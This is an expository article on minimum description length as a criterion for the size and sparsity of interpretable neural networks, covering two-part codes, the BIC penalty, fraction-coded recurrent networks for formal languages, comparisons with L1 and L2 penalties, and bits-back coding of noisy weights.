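# Minimum description length as a criterion for the size and sparsity of interpretable neural networks

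## How a description length scores a model

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle in statistics and machine learning for choosing between models of the same data. It scores each model by the length of a message from which a receiver could rebuild the data exactly. The message first describes the model and then whatever the model leaves unexplained, and MDL selects the model with the shortest message. A model with more parameters takes longer to describe but usually leaves smaller errors to correct. Because complexity and error are both measured as message length, they can be added without choosing how to weight one against the other.

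The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it in an agreed code. When the logarithms are natural (written ln below), the length is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights. People who want to see which inputs matter and how they combine often start by making the network smaller, because each connection with a non-zero weight is one more thing to account for. Sparsity, the property of having few non-zero weights or few active parts of some other kind, therefore serves as a proxy for readability that a computer can measure during training. But minimizing size alone would lead to a network that computes nothing useful. Description length provides a stopping point, because removing a part shortens the total message only if the part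 takes more bits to describe than the extra error takes to correct.

The theory does not settle whether the shortest network is also the easiest to read, which has to be tested empirically. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, a standard introduction by Peter Grünwald, makes only a related point. A Bayesian analysis of evolutionary trees can produce a weighted mixture of quite different trees, which is almost impossible to interpret, and a biologist who wants insight needs a single tree. This is a reason to choose one model, but it does not guarantee that the shortest one will be clear.

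### Origins

The idea of measuring regularity by the length of a description dates from the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed what is now called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence and then halts. Grünwald illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line loop can print a sequence that repeats 0001 throughout. If the sequence records the tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence.

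Kolmogorov complexity is impractical as a criterion because no program can compute it for every sequence. Suppose one could. A second program could then run through all sequences in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds some large number of bits, say a billion. This second program consists of the first program, a loop and the number one billion, so it is much shorter than a billion bits (if it is not, a larger threshold will do). It would therefore print a sequence that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. A second problem is that, with small samples, the constant difference in complexity between two programming languages can outweigh everything else, making the choice of model depend on details of syntax.

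The practical remedy is a weaker description language. A description language is an agreed set of parts and rules for writing the model, and it determines what counts as short. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) describes MDL this way, as a move from general-purpose programs to a less powerful formalism such as a context-free grammar. The drawback, as Grünwald points out, is that some regular sequences will never be compressed. For example, a description language of polynomials has no short way to state the digits of π, although a short program can print them.

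Chris Wallace and D. M. Boulton published the first statistical method of this kind, later called minimum message length, in 1968, without knowing of Kolmogorov's work. Jorma Rissanen, who did know of it, followed in 1978 with *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) credits that paper with the term MDL and with the first analysis of its two-part message for models with real-valued parameters. The two schools often reach similar results in practice. Wallace's codes minimise the expected message length under a prior belief about the parameters, whereas researchers in Rissanen's tradition look for codes that do well in the worst case and treat a prior as a technical device.

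### Code lengths and probabilities

A code assigns each possible outcome a codeword, which is a string of 0s and 1s. MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If a = 0, b = 10 and c = 11, a receiver can only read 01011 as abc. If c were 01 instead, the codeword for a would be the beginning of the codeword for c, and 010 could mean either ab or ca.

The prefix property makes short codewords scarce. A codeword of length L uses up a share 2^−L of all longer strings, because no other codeword may begin with it. The shares in any prefix code therefore add up to at most 1, which is known as the Kraft inequality. In the example they are ½, ¼ and ¼. Because the shares are never negative and add up to at most 1, they can be treated as probabilities. Conversely, given a probability for every outcome, one can build a prefix code in which an outcome of probability p has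 a codeword of length −log₂ p, rounded up to a whole number. An outcome of probability 1/8 needs 3 bits, and an outcome that is certain needs none. The logarithm also suits messages made of several codewords, since the probabilities of independent outcomes multiply while the lengths of their codewords add.

Rounding code lengths up to whole bits hardly matters, because a sender can build one code for the whole data set, so that rounding adds at most one bit to the entire message. The theory therefore leaves rounding out, and it uses only the lengths of the codewords.

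Grünwald's third example is a sequence of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. A code built on a probability of 1/5 for a 1 uses 2.32 bits for each 1 and 0.32 bits for each 0, or about 7,220 bits for the whole sequence. If the data come from a distribution P, no code has a shorter expected length than the one with lengths −log P. A code built on a wrong probability therefore uses more bits on average, which is why code length can measure how well a model fits.

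The sender and receiver have to agree on the code before they see the data. Otherwise, they could assign the codeword 1 to the observed sequence and claim to have compressed it to a single bit. With a code fixed in advance, the chance that a sequence of fair coin tosses shrinks by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

### A message in two parts

A statistical model usually comes with adjustable parameters, so it is a whole family of distributions. A family does not determine a code, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes, because the correspondence between lengths and probabilities holds for one distribution at a time. The sender cannot simply use the member that fits best, since the receiver, who has not seen the data, would not know which one that was. The oldest solution is the two-part code, which first states a particular member H of the family and then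 states the data D in the code that belongs to H:

total = L(H) + L(D | H)

The first part is the model term, and the second, which covers whatever H leaves unexplained, is the data term.

The data term has one natural choice, L(D | H) = −log P(D | H), which is the negative log-likelihood that statisticians already use to measure fit. Grünwald shows that any other choice can lead to the wrong model even with only two candidates and unlimited data. The model term has no such unique choice, because a hypothesis that is short in one code may be very long in another. Grünwald notes that, for a wide variety of models, any fixed code for hypotheses eventually leads to the true one if it is among the candidates, but this may require far more data than anyone has. The code must also stay the same as the sample grows. Otherwise one could reserve the codewords, at every sample size, for models that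 memorize exactly that many observations, and the criterion would overfit however much data there was.

A fairly broad range of scores can thus serve as the model term. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a description length as any score for predictors that satisfies the Kraft inequality, which implies that at most 2^k predictors can have a length of k bits or less. Counting parameters gives one such score if each parameter is stored in a fixed number of bits. Yang and colleagues add that continuous parameters first need a grid or some other coding scheme, because a real number with infinitely many digits would take an infinitely long message. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the grid, for both the data and the parameters.

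### The data term for Gaussian errors

Suppose that a model predicts a value h(x) for each of n targets y. To turn its errors into a code length one needs a probability for them, and the usual choice is a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The negative log-likelihood of the targets is then

(1/2σ²) × (sum of squared errors) + (n/2) ln(2πσ²)

The value of σ² that makes this expression smallest is the mean squared error of the model, or MSE. With that value the first term becomes n/2, whatever the model, and the data term simplifies to

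(n/2) ln MSE + (n/2)(1 + ln 2π)

The second piece is about 1.42 nats per observation for every candidate, so it does not affect the choice. The remaining piece is (n/2) ln MSE, so halving the mean squared error saves half a bit per observation. The message must also include σ² and the inputs x, but every candidate needs one variance and uses the same code for the inputs, so these lengths cancel too.

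Assuming Gaussian errors is a choice of code and doesn't require any belief about what produces the errors. If the errors have a different distribution, the receiver can still reconstruct the data, but the message will be longer than necessary.

This derivation has a gap, because a Gaussian gives a density, not a probability. Real measurements have a finite precision, which here means the width δ of the grid to which each number is rounded before coding. The probability of a recorded target is therefore roughly the density at that value times δ, which adds ln(1/δ) nats per target to the description length. For 100 targets with two decimal places, this adds 100 × ln 100, or about 460 nats. That is far more than most of the differences between models, but it is the same for every model and cancels when they are compared.

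The cancellation requires errors much larger than the recording precision δ, so that the density is nearly constant across one cell of the grid. As the errors shrink, (n/2) ln MSE falls without limit, but the true code length of the data cannot drop below zero. Once the standard deviation of the errors is below about a quarter of δ, the formula gives a negative length. Errors on noisy measurements rarely get this small, but errors on targets computed from an exact formula can.

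### The price of one real parameter

Parameters also need a grid, and the sender chooses its width. With a coarser grid, each parameter takes fewer digits to encode, but rounding moves it further from its best value, which lengthens the data term. The best width minimizes the combined length of the parameters and the data term.

Near its minimum the data term is approximately a parabola in the parameter. Its curvature is nI, where n is the number of observations and I is the Fisher information per observation, a measure of how sharply the fit deteriorates as the parameter moves. A shift of size e therefore costs nIe²/2 nats. On a grid of width d the rounding error lies anywhere between −d/2 and d/2, with an average square of d²/12, so that rounding costs nId²/24 nats on average. If the parameter may lie anywhere in a range of width R, there are R/d grid points to choose from, and naming one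 of them costs ln(R/d) nats. The price of the parameter is the sum:

nId²/24 + ln(R/d)

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives d² = 12/(nI). At this width the rounding loss is exactly half a nat, and the price becomes

½ ln n + [ln R + ½ ln(I/12) + ½]

Nothing inside the brackets grows with n. Grünwald, Kontkanen and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling*, give essentially this derivation for a general prior and trace it to a 1987 paper by Wallace and Freeman. They also report that the minimum is very broad, which is consistent with the formula: a grid twice as fine as the best one lengthens the message by about 0.3 nats, and a grid twice as coarse by about 0.8. The receiver needs to know the grid width to decode the parameter. Because a rough value is good enough, the sender and receiver can agree on a width in advance, based on the information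 they expect the data to carry, and the message need not state it.

Suppose the mean of 100 measurements is to be encoded, the error variance is 1, so that I = 1, and the possible values of the mean span a range of 10. The best grid then has a width of 0.35, about three and a half times the standard error. Naming one of its 29 or so cells takes 3.36 nats and rounding adds 0.50, for a total of 3.86. The ½ ln n term accounts for 2.30 of these. With 10,000 measurements, the best grid is ten times finer and the total rises to 6.17 nats.

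The ½ in ½ ln n arises because the standard error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The number of distinguishable parameter values therefore grows as √n, and the logarithm of √n is ½ ln n. For a parameter estimated from a count between 0 and n, the obvious code, described in Grünwald's tutorial, ignores this limit on precision and reserves a codeword for each of the n + 1 possible frequencies. This takes a length of ln(n + 1), about twice as much as necessary. Codes that don't round parameters also lead to ½ ln n. For example, one can average the likelihood over all parameter values and encode the data with the single resulting code. Under regularity conditions, its length exceeds that of the best fit by ½ ln n per parameter, plus bounded terms.

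For a model with k parameters, then, the total is approximately

−ln P(D | best fit) + (k/2) ln n

Rissanen derived this expression from the two-part code in 1978, and Gideon Schwarz derived it from Bayesian model selection the same year. Statisticians call it the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, and many textbooks print it multiplied by two. The model term (k/2) ln n is the BIC penalty.

Coin tosses give a simple check that doesn't depend on recording precision. A code for a fair coin uses exactly 1,000 bits for 1,000 tosses. A code for a biased coin must also include the bias, which adds a BIC penalty of ½ log₂ 1,000, or about 5 bits. If the coin lands heads 530 times, using the best-fitting bias saves only 2.6 bits on the tosses, so the fair coin remains the better description. With 560 heads it saves 10.4 bits, which is more than the penalty, so the biased coin is the better description.

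### A line, a quadratic and a cubic

Curve fitting is the standard illustration of the procedure. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points with distinct inputs, so choosing by error alone always favours the most complicated curve. In an invented example with 100 points, the best-fitting line, quadratic and cubic leave residual variances of 4.00, 1.00 and 0.99. Each parameter adds ½ ln 100 = 2.30 nats to the description length, and the table omits whatever is the same for all three curves.

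| Curve | Parameters | Residual variance | Data term, (n/2) ln MSE | Model term, (k/2) ln n | Total in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 4.00 | 69.3 | 4.6 | 73.9 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.99 | −0.5 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

The quadratic has the shortest total. Compared with the line, it has one extra coefficient, which takes 2.3 nats to describe and shortens the description of the data by 69.3. The cubic's extra coefficient takes another 2.3 nats and shortens the description of the data by only 0.5. To offset the 2.3 nats, it would have had to reduce the residual variance by about 4.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The negative entry for the cubic results from the omitted constants, which would add about 602 nats to every row if the targets were recorded to two decimal places.

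The quadratic's code length is 1.8 nats shorter than the cubic's and 67 nats shorter than the line's. Because a code length is the negative logarithm of a probability, the 1.8 nats correspond to a probability ratio of about six to one, which is a mild preference. The 67 nats correspond to a ratio of about 10^29 to one, which is decisive.

The mild preference would survive in nearly every case if the table included the bracketed terms of the parameter code length, which depend on the range R and the Fisher information. The full code length of a parameter is ln(R/d) nats to specify its value plus half a nat for rounding. The cubic saves almost exactly half a nat, so it could tie only if the receiver already knew the cubic coefficient to within a single cell of the grid.

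The model that MDL selects depends on the amount of data. If the residual variances stayed the same as the number of points n grew, the saving from the cubic term would grow in proportion to n, while the penalty for its extra parameter would grow only as ½ ln n. MDL would then select the cubic over the quadratic above about 640 points. Grünwald describes the same behaviour for data that follow an exponential curve with added noise. No polynomial matches that curve exactly, and the degree that MDL selects keeps rising with the sample size. On this view, preferring simple models is a strategy for limited data and does not imply that the world is simple.

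### Conditions on the half-log price

*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how image-labelling software learns from people's corrections, lists the assumptions behind the derivation of ½ ln n. The observations are independent and come from some member of the model family. The true parameter lies inside its permitted range, not on the edge. The recording precision of the data stays fixed as the sample grows. The Fisher information is non-singular, which means that changing the parameters in any direction changes the predictions. Under these assumptions, the total equals the data term at the best fit plus (k/2) log n, up to a remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. If the number of parameters is not fixed in advance, the message needs a few more bits to state it.

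Even when all of this holds, the remainder can decide a comparison in a small sample. Grünwald reports an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two models from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities such as light intensity. Fechner's model makes perceived intensity a logarithmic function of physical intensity, and Stevens' model makes it a power function. Both have two free parameters. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each sample. Stevens' model fitted better in 67 per cent of them. BIC penalizes the two models equally, so it would have chosen the wrong model in all of those cases. Later versions of MDL include a term for the flexibility of the functional form, which is larger for Stevens' model and corrects for its advantage. For this reason Grünwald objects to the common claim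 that MDL and BIC are the same, and he adds that BIC often performs poorly in practice.

For neural networks the more serious condition is that n must be large compared with k. Grünwald cites work by Foster and Stine showing that the BIC approximation holds when the number of parameters stays fixed while the sample grows. As k approaches n, each additional parameter adds much less than ½ ln n to the complexity of the model. A modern network may well have more weights than training examples. The data may also be unable to identify some weights because different settings produce the same output, in which case the Fisher information is singular and the parabola used in the derivation is flat in some directions. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* notes that k is the number of dimensions the data can identify, which is not necessarily the number of parameters in the network. Adding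 ½ ln n to the description length for every weight of such a network is therefore a convention that has to be justified by its results. Otherwise, the description length of the weights has to be calculated in another way, for example from how much noise each weight tolerates.

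## Recurrent networks with weights written as fractions

One convention adds half the logarithm of the sample size to the description length for every weight. A more literal method is to encode the whole network, including its wiring, as a string of bits and count the bits. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla, Roni Katzir and colleagues in Paris and Tel Aviv have done this since 2021 for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and feeds some of its values back in at the next step, which gives it a memory.

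The group works mostly with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the language a^n b^n contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and the data term is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the symbols that came next. Ordinary training minimizes the same quantity, called cross-entropy loss. Since a known grammar generates the strings, one can calculate the best achievable data term and see how far a network falls short of it.

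### The code for a network

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a code in which the message begins with the number of units. For each unit, the message then gives the activation function, the number of outgoing connections, the connections, and the bias, if any, which is a constant added to the unit's input. Each connection consists of the number of its target unit, a weight, and one bit for whether the value arrives at the same step or the next one. Lan, Geyer and colleagues chose by hand how many extra bits each activation function takes. A linear unit takes none and squaring takes 2. The floor function (which rounds down), the sigmoid (which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1) and the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) take 4 each, and a step function, which outputs only 0 or 1, takes 8.

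Each weight is a fraction, sent as one bit for the sign followed by codewords for the numerator and the denominator. The code for whole numbers is prefix-free so that the receiver can tell where the numerator ends. Each codeword has one 1 for each binary digit of the number, then a 0 as a separator, then the digits, so a number with d binary digits takes 2d + 1 bits. In Lan and colleagues' 2024 worked example, the number 2 (binary 10) becomes 11010 and the number 5 (binary 101) becomes 1110101.

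Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, illustrate the code with the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. Following the pattern of the worked example, their lengths are:

| Weight | Fraction | Sign | Numerator | Denominator | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 1 | 23 | 33 | 57 |

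The smaller weight takes more than four times as many bits because writing it exactly requires more digits. With this code, the sender and receiver do not need to agree on a grid in advance, since each fraction has its own precision. A longer fraction reduces the total description length only if its extra digits save more bits in the data term than they add to the model term.

### A counter with one hidden unit

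The network that Lan, Geyer and colleagues obtained for a^n b^n from 500 training strings is small enough to read in full. It has a single hidden unit, three input units and three output units, with one input and one output for each of the symbols a, b and #. The marker # opens and closes every string. In the grammar behind the strings, each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7 and by the first b with probability 0.3.

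The hidden unit is a counter. A recurrent connection of weight 1 preserves its previous value, a bias of −1 lowers it at every step, and each a in the input adds 2, so its value rises by one with each a and falls by one with each b. The ReLU keeps it at zero at the opening marker.

The output for a has a bias of 7/3, and its connection from input b has a weight of −3, so it drops below zero whenever the input is b. The output for b is a step function of the counter, so it equals 1 while the counter is above zero. The output for # is always the sigmoid of −15, about 0.0000003. Setting negative outputs to zero and dividing each output by the sum of all three gives the probabilities.

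| Symbol just read | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening # | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | a |
| k-th a | k | 7/3 | 1 | a with 0.7, b with 0.3 |
| k-th b, before the last | n − k | 0 | 1 | b |
| Last b | 0 | 0 | 0 | # |

In the last row, only the tiny output for # is left, and dividing it by itself gives a probability of 1. By tracing the values, Lan, Geyer and colleagues proved that the network gives the right probabilities for every n, to within one part in a million, which no finite test set could have established. By the code above, the seven weights and biases take 65 bits, a little under half of the 139 bits that Abudy and colleagues report for the whole network. The fraction 7/3 exactly equals the odds of 0.7 to 0.3. The frequencies in a sample of 500 strings would differ slightly from these odds, but matching those frequencies closely would usually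 require a longer fraction and save only a bit or two.

The same method produced a network that adds binary numbers. One unit sums the two incoming digits and the carry, another halves that sum and rounds it down to get the new carry, and the output subtracts twice the new carry from the sum. The search used only the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, but the network is provably correct for all pairs. For comparison, the authors trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks on each task. None reached 100 per cent accuracy on any task, even though they chose the best one by its test results.

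Reading a network can also expose its mistakes. Dyck-1 is the language of balanced brackets of one kind, and the network for it never closes a bracket that is not open. But the grammar opens a new bracket with a constant probability of 0.3, while the network's probability of opening one falls as more brackets are open. Deep nesting is rare, so this error adds very little to the data term.

### Information in the digits of a weight

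The usual way to regularize a network is to add a penalty on the size of its weights to the training loss. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. L1 also tends to push weights to exactly zero, so it is often used to make networks sparse. Both penalties rank the two weights in the earlier example in the opposite order from the fraction code. The L1 penalty is about 4.5 times as large for 1/10 as for 0.02234, and the L2 penalty is about twenty times as large.

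Neither the L1 nor the L2 penalty depends on how many digits it takes to write a weight. Abudy's (2025) master's thesis, *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives an extreme example. One could convert *War and Peace* into a string of bits and write them after the binary point of a single weight. That weight would be smaller than 1, so L1 and L2 would add little penalty for it, and a count of non-zero weights would increase by only one.

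In the fraction code, hiding data like this lengthens the message. Storing m bits after the binary point takes a numerator of m binary digits and a denominator of m + 1, and encoding both with the sign takes 4m + 5 bits. A thousand random bits would take 4,005 bits to hide in a weight, but only 1,000 to send in the data term. Memorizing a passage shortens the message only if the data repeat it several times, which makes it a regularity worth encoding.

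L1 and L2 penalties on the size of weights also discourage large weights that are simple and useful. In their 2024 paper, Lan and colleagues built by hand a correct network for a^n b^n in a standard architecture, the LSTM, whose internal switches open or close fully only if their inputs are large. They used weights of 127, which take 19 bits each as fractions but add 16,129 each to the sum of squares. The best of 3,360 LSTMs trained in the ordinary way first fails at n = 73. This faulty network still scored better than the correct one at every strength of L1 and L2 they tried, but it scored worse under MDL, with about 5,900 against 3,900 (lower is better).

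The argument about hidden digits assumes that weights can have many digits. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) examines the case where every weight is a multiple of a fixed step and lies below a fixed maximum, so each weight holds only a limited number of bits. Most of the information must therefore lie in which connections are non-zero, and each non-zero connection adds at least a fixed amount to the penalty. For networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, Musat proves that the smallest penalty with which a network can compute a function grows in proportion to K / log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, so L1 and L2 penalties favour short programs when weights are restricted in this way.

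This narrows the objection to L1 and L2 but doesn't remove it. Musat's theorem concerns the best possible network, which training may never reach. It also assumes evenly spaced weights, whereas the floating-point formats common in training keep as many significant digits for a tiny number as for a large one. Lan and colleagues, for their part, concede that gradient descent, the standard method of training by small steps down the slope of the loss, would most probably never arrive at a weight whose digits encode a book. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether L1 and L2 fail in practice.

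### Searching from a correct network

Abudy and colleagues ran such experiments on six formal languages: a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n, Dyck-1, Dyck-2 (balanced brackets of two kinds), nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they started the search from a network that was already correct, which a sound objective should not replace with a worse one. The networks for a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and Dyck-2 came from the 2021 work, and the one for Dyck-1 came from a genetic search with MDL. They built the networks for nested sums and English by hand.

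The search was a genetic algorithm. It keeps a large population of networks, draws two at a time, and replaces the worse-scoring one with a randomly altered copy of the other. The alteration can add or remove a unit or connection, switch an activation function, or change a weight. The authors placed the correct network in the starting population and ran the search on 500 training strings with MDL, L1, L2, or no penalty except a ceiling of three times the correct network's description length.

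They then tested each chosen network on all strings up to a certain length, weighting each string by its true probability. The last four columns of the table show the percentage by which each network's data term differed from the best achievable one.

| Language | Correct network, bits | MDL choice, bits | L1 choice, bits | MDL gap | L1 gap | L2 gap | No-penalty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
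| a^n b^n | 139 | 139 | 460 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 241 | 241 | 366 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 753 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 1,629 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | 1,268 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| English fragment | 870 | 414 | 1,215 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL has the smallest gap in every row. The L1 figures make L1 look better than it is, because five of its six networks assigned zero probability to a symbol that occurred. Such a symbol has an infinite code length, but the zero was replaced with 10^−10, or about 33 bits. All six L2 networks had the same fault, as did the MDL network for the English fragment.

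For Dyck-2, adding the two terms shows what each objective did:

| Network | Model term | Data term, training | Total bits | Test gap, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct network | 579 | 2,121.5 | 2,700.5 | 0.0 |
| MDL choice | 327 | 2,130.3 | 2,457.3 | 2.0 |
| L1 choice | 1,629 | 2,009.6 | 3,638.6 | 16.1 |

The L1 network fits the training strings 112 bits better than the correct grammar does, which it can do only by fitting chance patterns in the sample. It also takes 1,050 more bits to describe.

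A smaller network scored better under MDL than the correct one because its description was 252 bits shorter and its data term only 8.8 bits longer. A correct network for Dyck-2 needs a stack, a memory that records which kind of bracket to close next. The hand-built network stores the stack as a single number in base 3. Opening a bracket multiplies the number by 3 and adds 1 or 2, closing one divides it by 3 and rounds down, and the remainder after division by 3 identifies the bracket on top. With 500 training strings, most of them short, describing the stack takes more bits than it saves in encoding the data.

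More data would reverse the choice between these two networks. The smaller one uses 0.0175 more bits per string on the training set and about 0.05 more on the test set. At those rates, the larger network's better fit would offset its extra 252 bits after roughly 5,000 to 14,000 strings. For their own attempt at Dyck-2, Lan, Geyer and colleagues used 20,000 strings so that the better fit of larger networks would outweigh their extra length.

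The result is what MDL should produce from a small sample, but it doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that only MDL never replaced a correct network with a worse one. The MDL networks for Dyck-2 and the English fragment are worse than the networks they replaced. In the English case, the smaller network even fitted the training strings slightly better, so the sample gave no reason to reject it. The true loss on Dyck-2 may also exceed 2.0 per cent, since the test covered only strings of up to ten symbols.

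A further experiment fixed the wiring and let the search change only weights and biases. For Dyck-2, MDL shortened the correct network from 579 to 490 bits without changing its predictions, while the gap was 2.8 per cent with L1 and 11.2 per cent with L2. The 490-bit network's total is 2,611.5 bits, still more than that of the flawed 327-bit network. The search kept a correct network because it could not reach the flawed one with the wiring fixed.

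The comparison with L1 has two weaknesses. The L1 network for Dyck-2 has a larger sum of absolute weights than the correct network, 36.0 against 27.3, so the penalty was too weak to outweigh the better fit, and a stronger one might have produced a different network. MDL has no penalty strength to set because both of its terms are in bits. The L1 penalty also seems to have left out the biases. The L1 value listed for the a^n b^n counter is 7, which is the sum of its four connection weights without its three biases, one of which is −15.

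Abudy and colleagues also took correct networks for three of the languages and trained them by gradient descent, with L1, L2 or no penalty. Test loss rose slightly in every case. For Dyck-1, the gap grew from 0.8 to 5.0 per cent with L1 and to 4.4 with L2, but only to 1.0 without a penalty. The description of the weights also became far longer, growing from 274 to more than 5,500 bits for a^n b^n. That increase is weak evidence of memorization, because even a tiny step turns a weight such as 15 into a number with many decimal places.

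### Finding the network without a head start

Starting a search from a correct network tests whether the objective keeps that network, but not whether the search could find it from a random start. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, ran the genetic search with MDL from random networks and allowed only common activation functions. The search found accurate networks for a^n b^n, Dyck-1 and a^n b^m c^(n+m). From 100 strings, it found a one-unit counter for a^n b^n that made no mistakes up to n = 35,000, the largest n tested. It failed on a^n b^n c^n, a^n b^n c^n d^n and Dyck-2.

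At least some of these failures came from the search. In the 2021 experiment on Dyck-2, the best network the search found had a total of 148,497 bits. A correct network, built by hand with a stack, had a total of 147,804 bits and so was better by the criterion, but the search never reached it. Lan, Geyer and colleagues suspect that a stack is useful only once it is complete, so that no series of small improvements leads to it.

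Gradient descent cannot replace genetic search here, because the length of a fraction has no useful slope. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 raises its length from 13 bits to 51, and a slightly different step could lead to any other length. Genetic search works despite these jumps, but it is slow. Each genetic run by Abudy and colleagues used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, on networks with at most a few dozen units, whereas their gradient-descent runs finished within an hour on a personal computer.

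The fraction code is also only one of many possible description languages. A weight could instead be written as a whole number and a count of decimal places, both in the same integer code. Then 0.02234 would take 33 bits instead of 57, but 7/3 would have no exact codeword. The counter for a^n b^n might then use 2.3, which takes 15 bits, and predict another a with probability 0.697 instead of 0.7. The difference is harmless here, but in a close comparison the choice of code could determine which network has the shorter total description length.

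Some of the same researchers used quite different codes in *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (Abudy, Lan and colleagues, 2023). A Hopfield network stores patterns and, given an input, returns a stored pattern that resembles it. The model term counted the bits of the stored images, and the data term counted the corrections needed to turn them into the noisy training images. One code used the same number of bits for every pixel, and another used more bits for grey pixels than for black or white ones. Both led to similar results, and in most cases the network stored one clean image for each digit in the data. This is some evidence that results can stay similar when the code changes, though the task was much easier.

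Abudy and colleagues suggest a differentiable substitute for the description length as one possible next step. Gates, learned switches that keep or remove a connection, provide such a substitute for the number of connections, but Lan and colleagues object that these methods still don't constrain the digits of the remaining weights. For larger networks, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops description-length objectives for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

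Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) also show, in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, that gradient descent can learn exact algorithms without a description-length term. They trained small recurrent controllers that read, write and move on an unlimited grid, using a plain squared error on the next action. From 25 worked examples of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits, a controller learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. The researchers then extracted discrete rules from the trained controllers and proved the rules equivalent to the intended algorithms.

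This counts against a general claim that the usual objectives prevent exact learning. But Papazov and colleagues used a much richer training signal, which showed the controller every symbol that an expert procedure wrote and every move it made. The grid also supplied the memory, whereas the networks of Lan, Geyer and colleagues had to form their own counters from finished strings, with nothing to indicate that counting was involved.

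## Pricing weights by how much noise they tolerate

The length of a fraction jumps with every small change in a weight, so gradient descent cannot shorten it. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) proposed a model term that changes smoothly and depends on how precisely each weight has to be stated. If a network predicts almost equally well with a weight anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the receiver needs only "about 0.5". If the predictions get worse as soon as the weight leaves 0.523, the message has to contain all three digits.

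An L2 penalty ignores differences in how much noise weights tolerate. Hinton and van Camp show that it equals the code length of weights that share one fine grid and one Gaussian code, so it depends on a weight's value and not on how precisely the data determine it. They instead learn the precision of each weight. Training adjusts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every weight, and the network computes with a noisy weight drawn from the Gaussian distribution Q with that mean and standard deviation. The expected squared error is then the squared error of the average output plus the output variance caused by the noise. A large s therefore lengthens the data term unless the predictions tolerate the noise, so it has to shorten the model term to compensate.

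### Getting bits back

Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed on 64 equally likely values for a weight, and the network predicts equally well with any of 8 of them. Naming one value takes 6 bits, but the sender can encode 3 bits of another message in the choice among the 8. If the receiver can work out which 8 values were acceptable, it can recover those 3 bits, so the weight itself takes only 3 of the 6 bits sent.

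The bits-back argument extends this to Gaussian noise. Before training, sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution P for the weights. The sender trains the network to get a distribution Q over the weights, then uses random bits to pick a value w from Q on a very fine grid of width t. Sending w in the code based on P takes −ln t − ln P(w) nats. The sender then transmits the errors that the network makes with these weights. The receiver, who already has the inputs, adds the errors to the network's outputs to get the exact targets. The receiver can then rerun the same training on the inputs and targets, arrive at the same Q, and work out which random bits led to w. These bits amount to −ln t − ln Q(w) nats, which are subtracted from the message length.

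The net price is ln Q(w) − ln P(w), so the grid width cancels. Its average over Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For a Gaussian prior with mean m and standard deviation σ it is

ln(σ/s) + [s² + (μ − m)² − σ²] / (2σ²)

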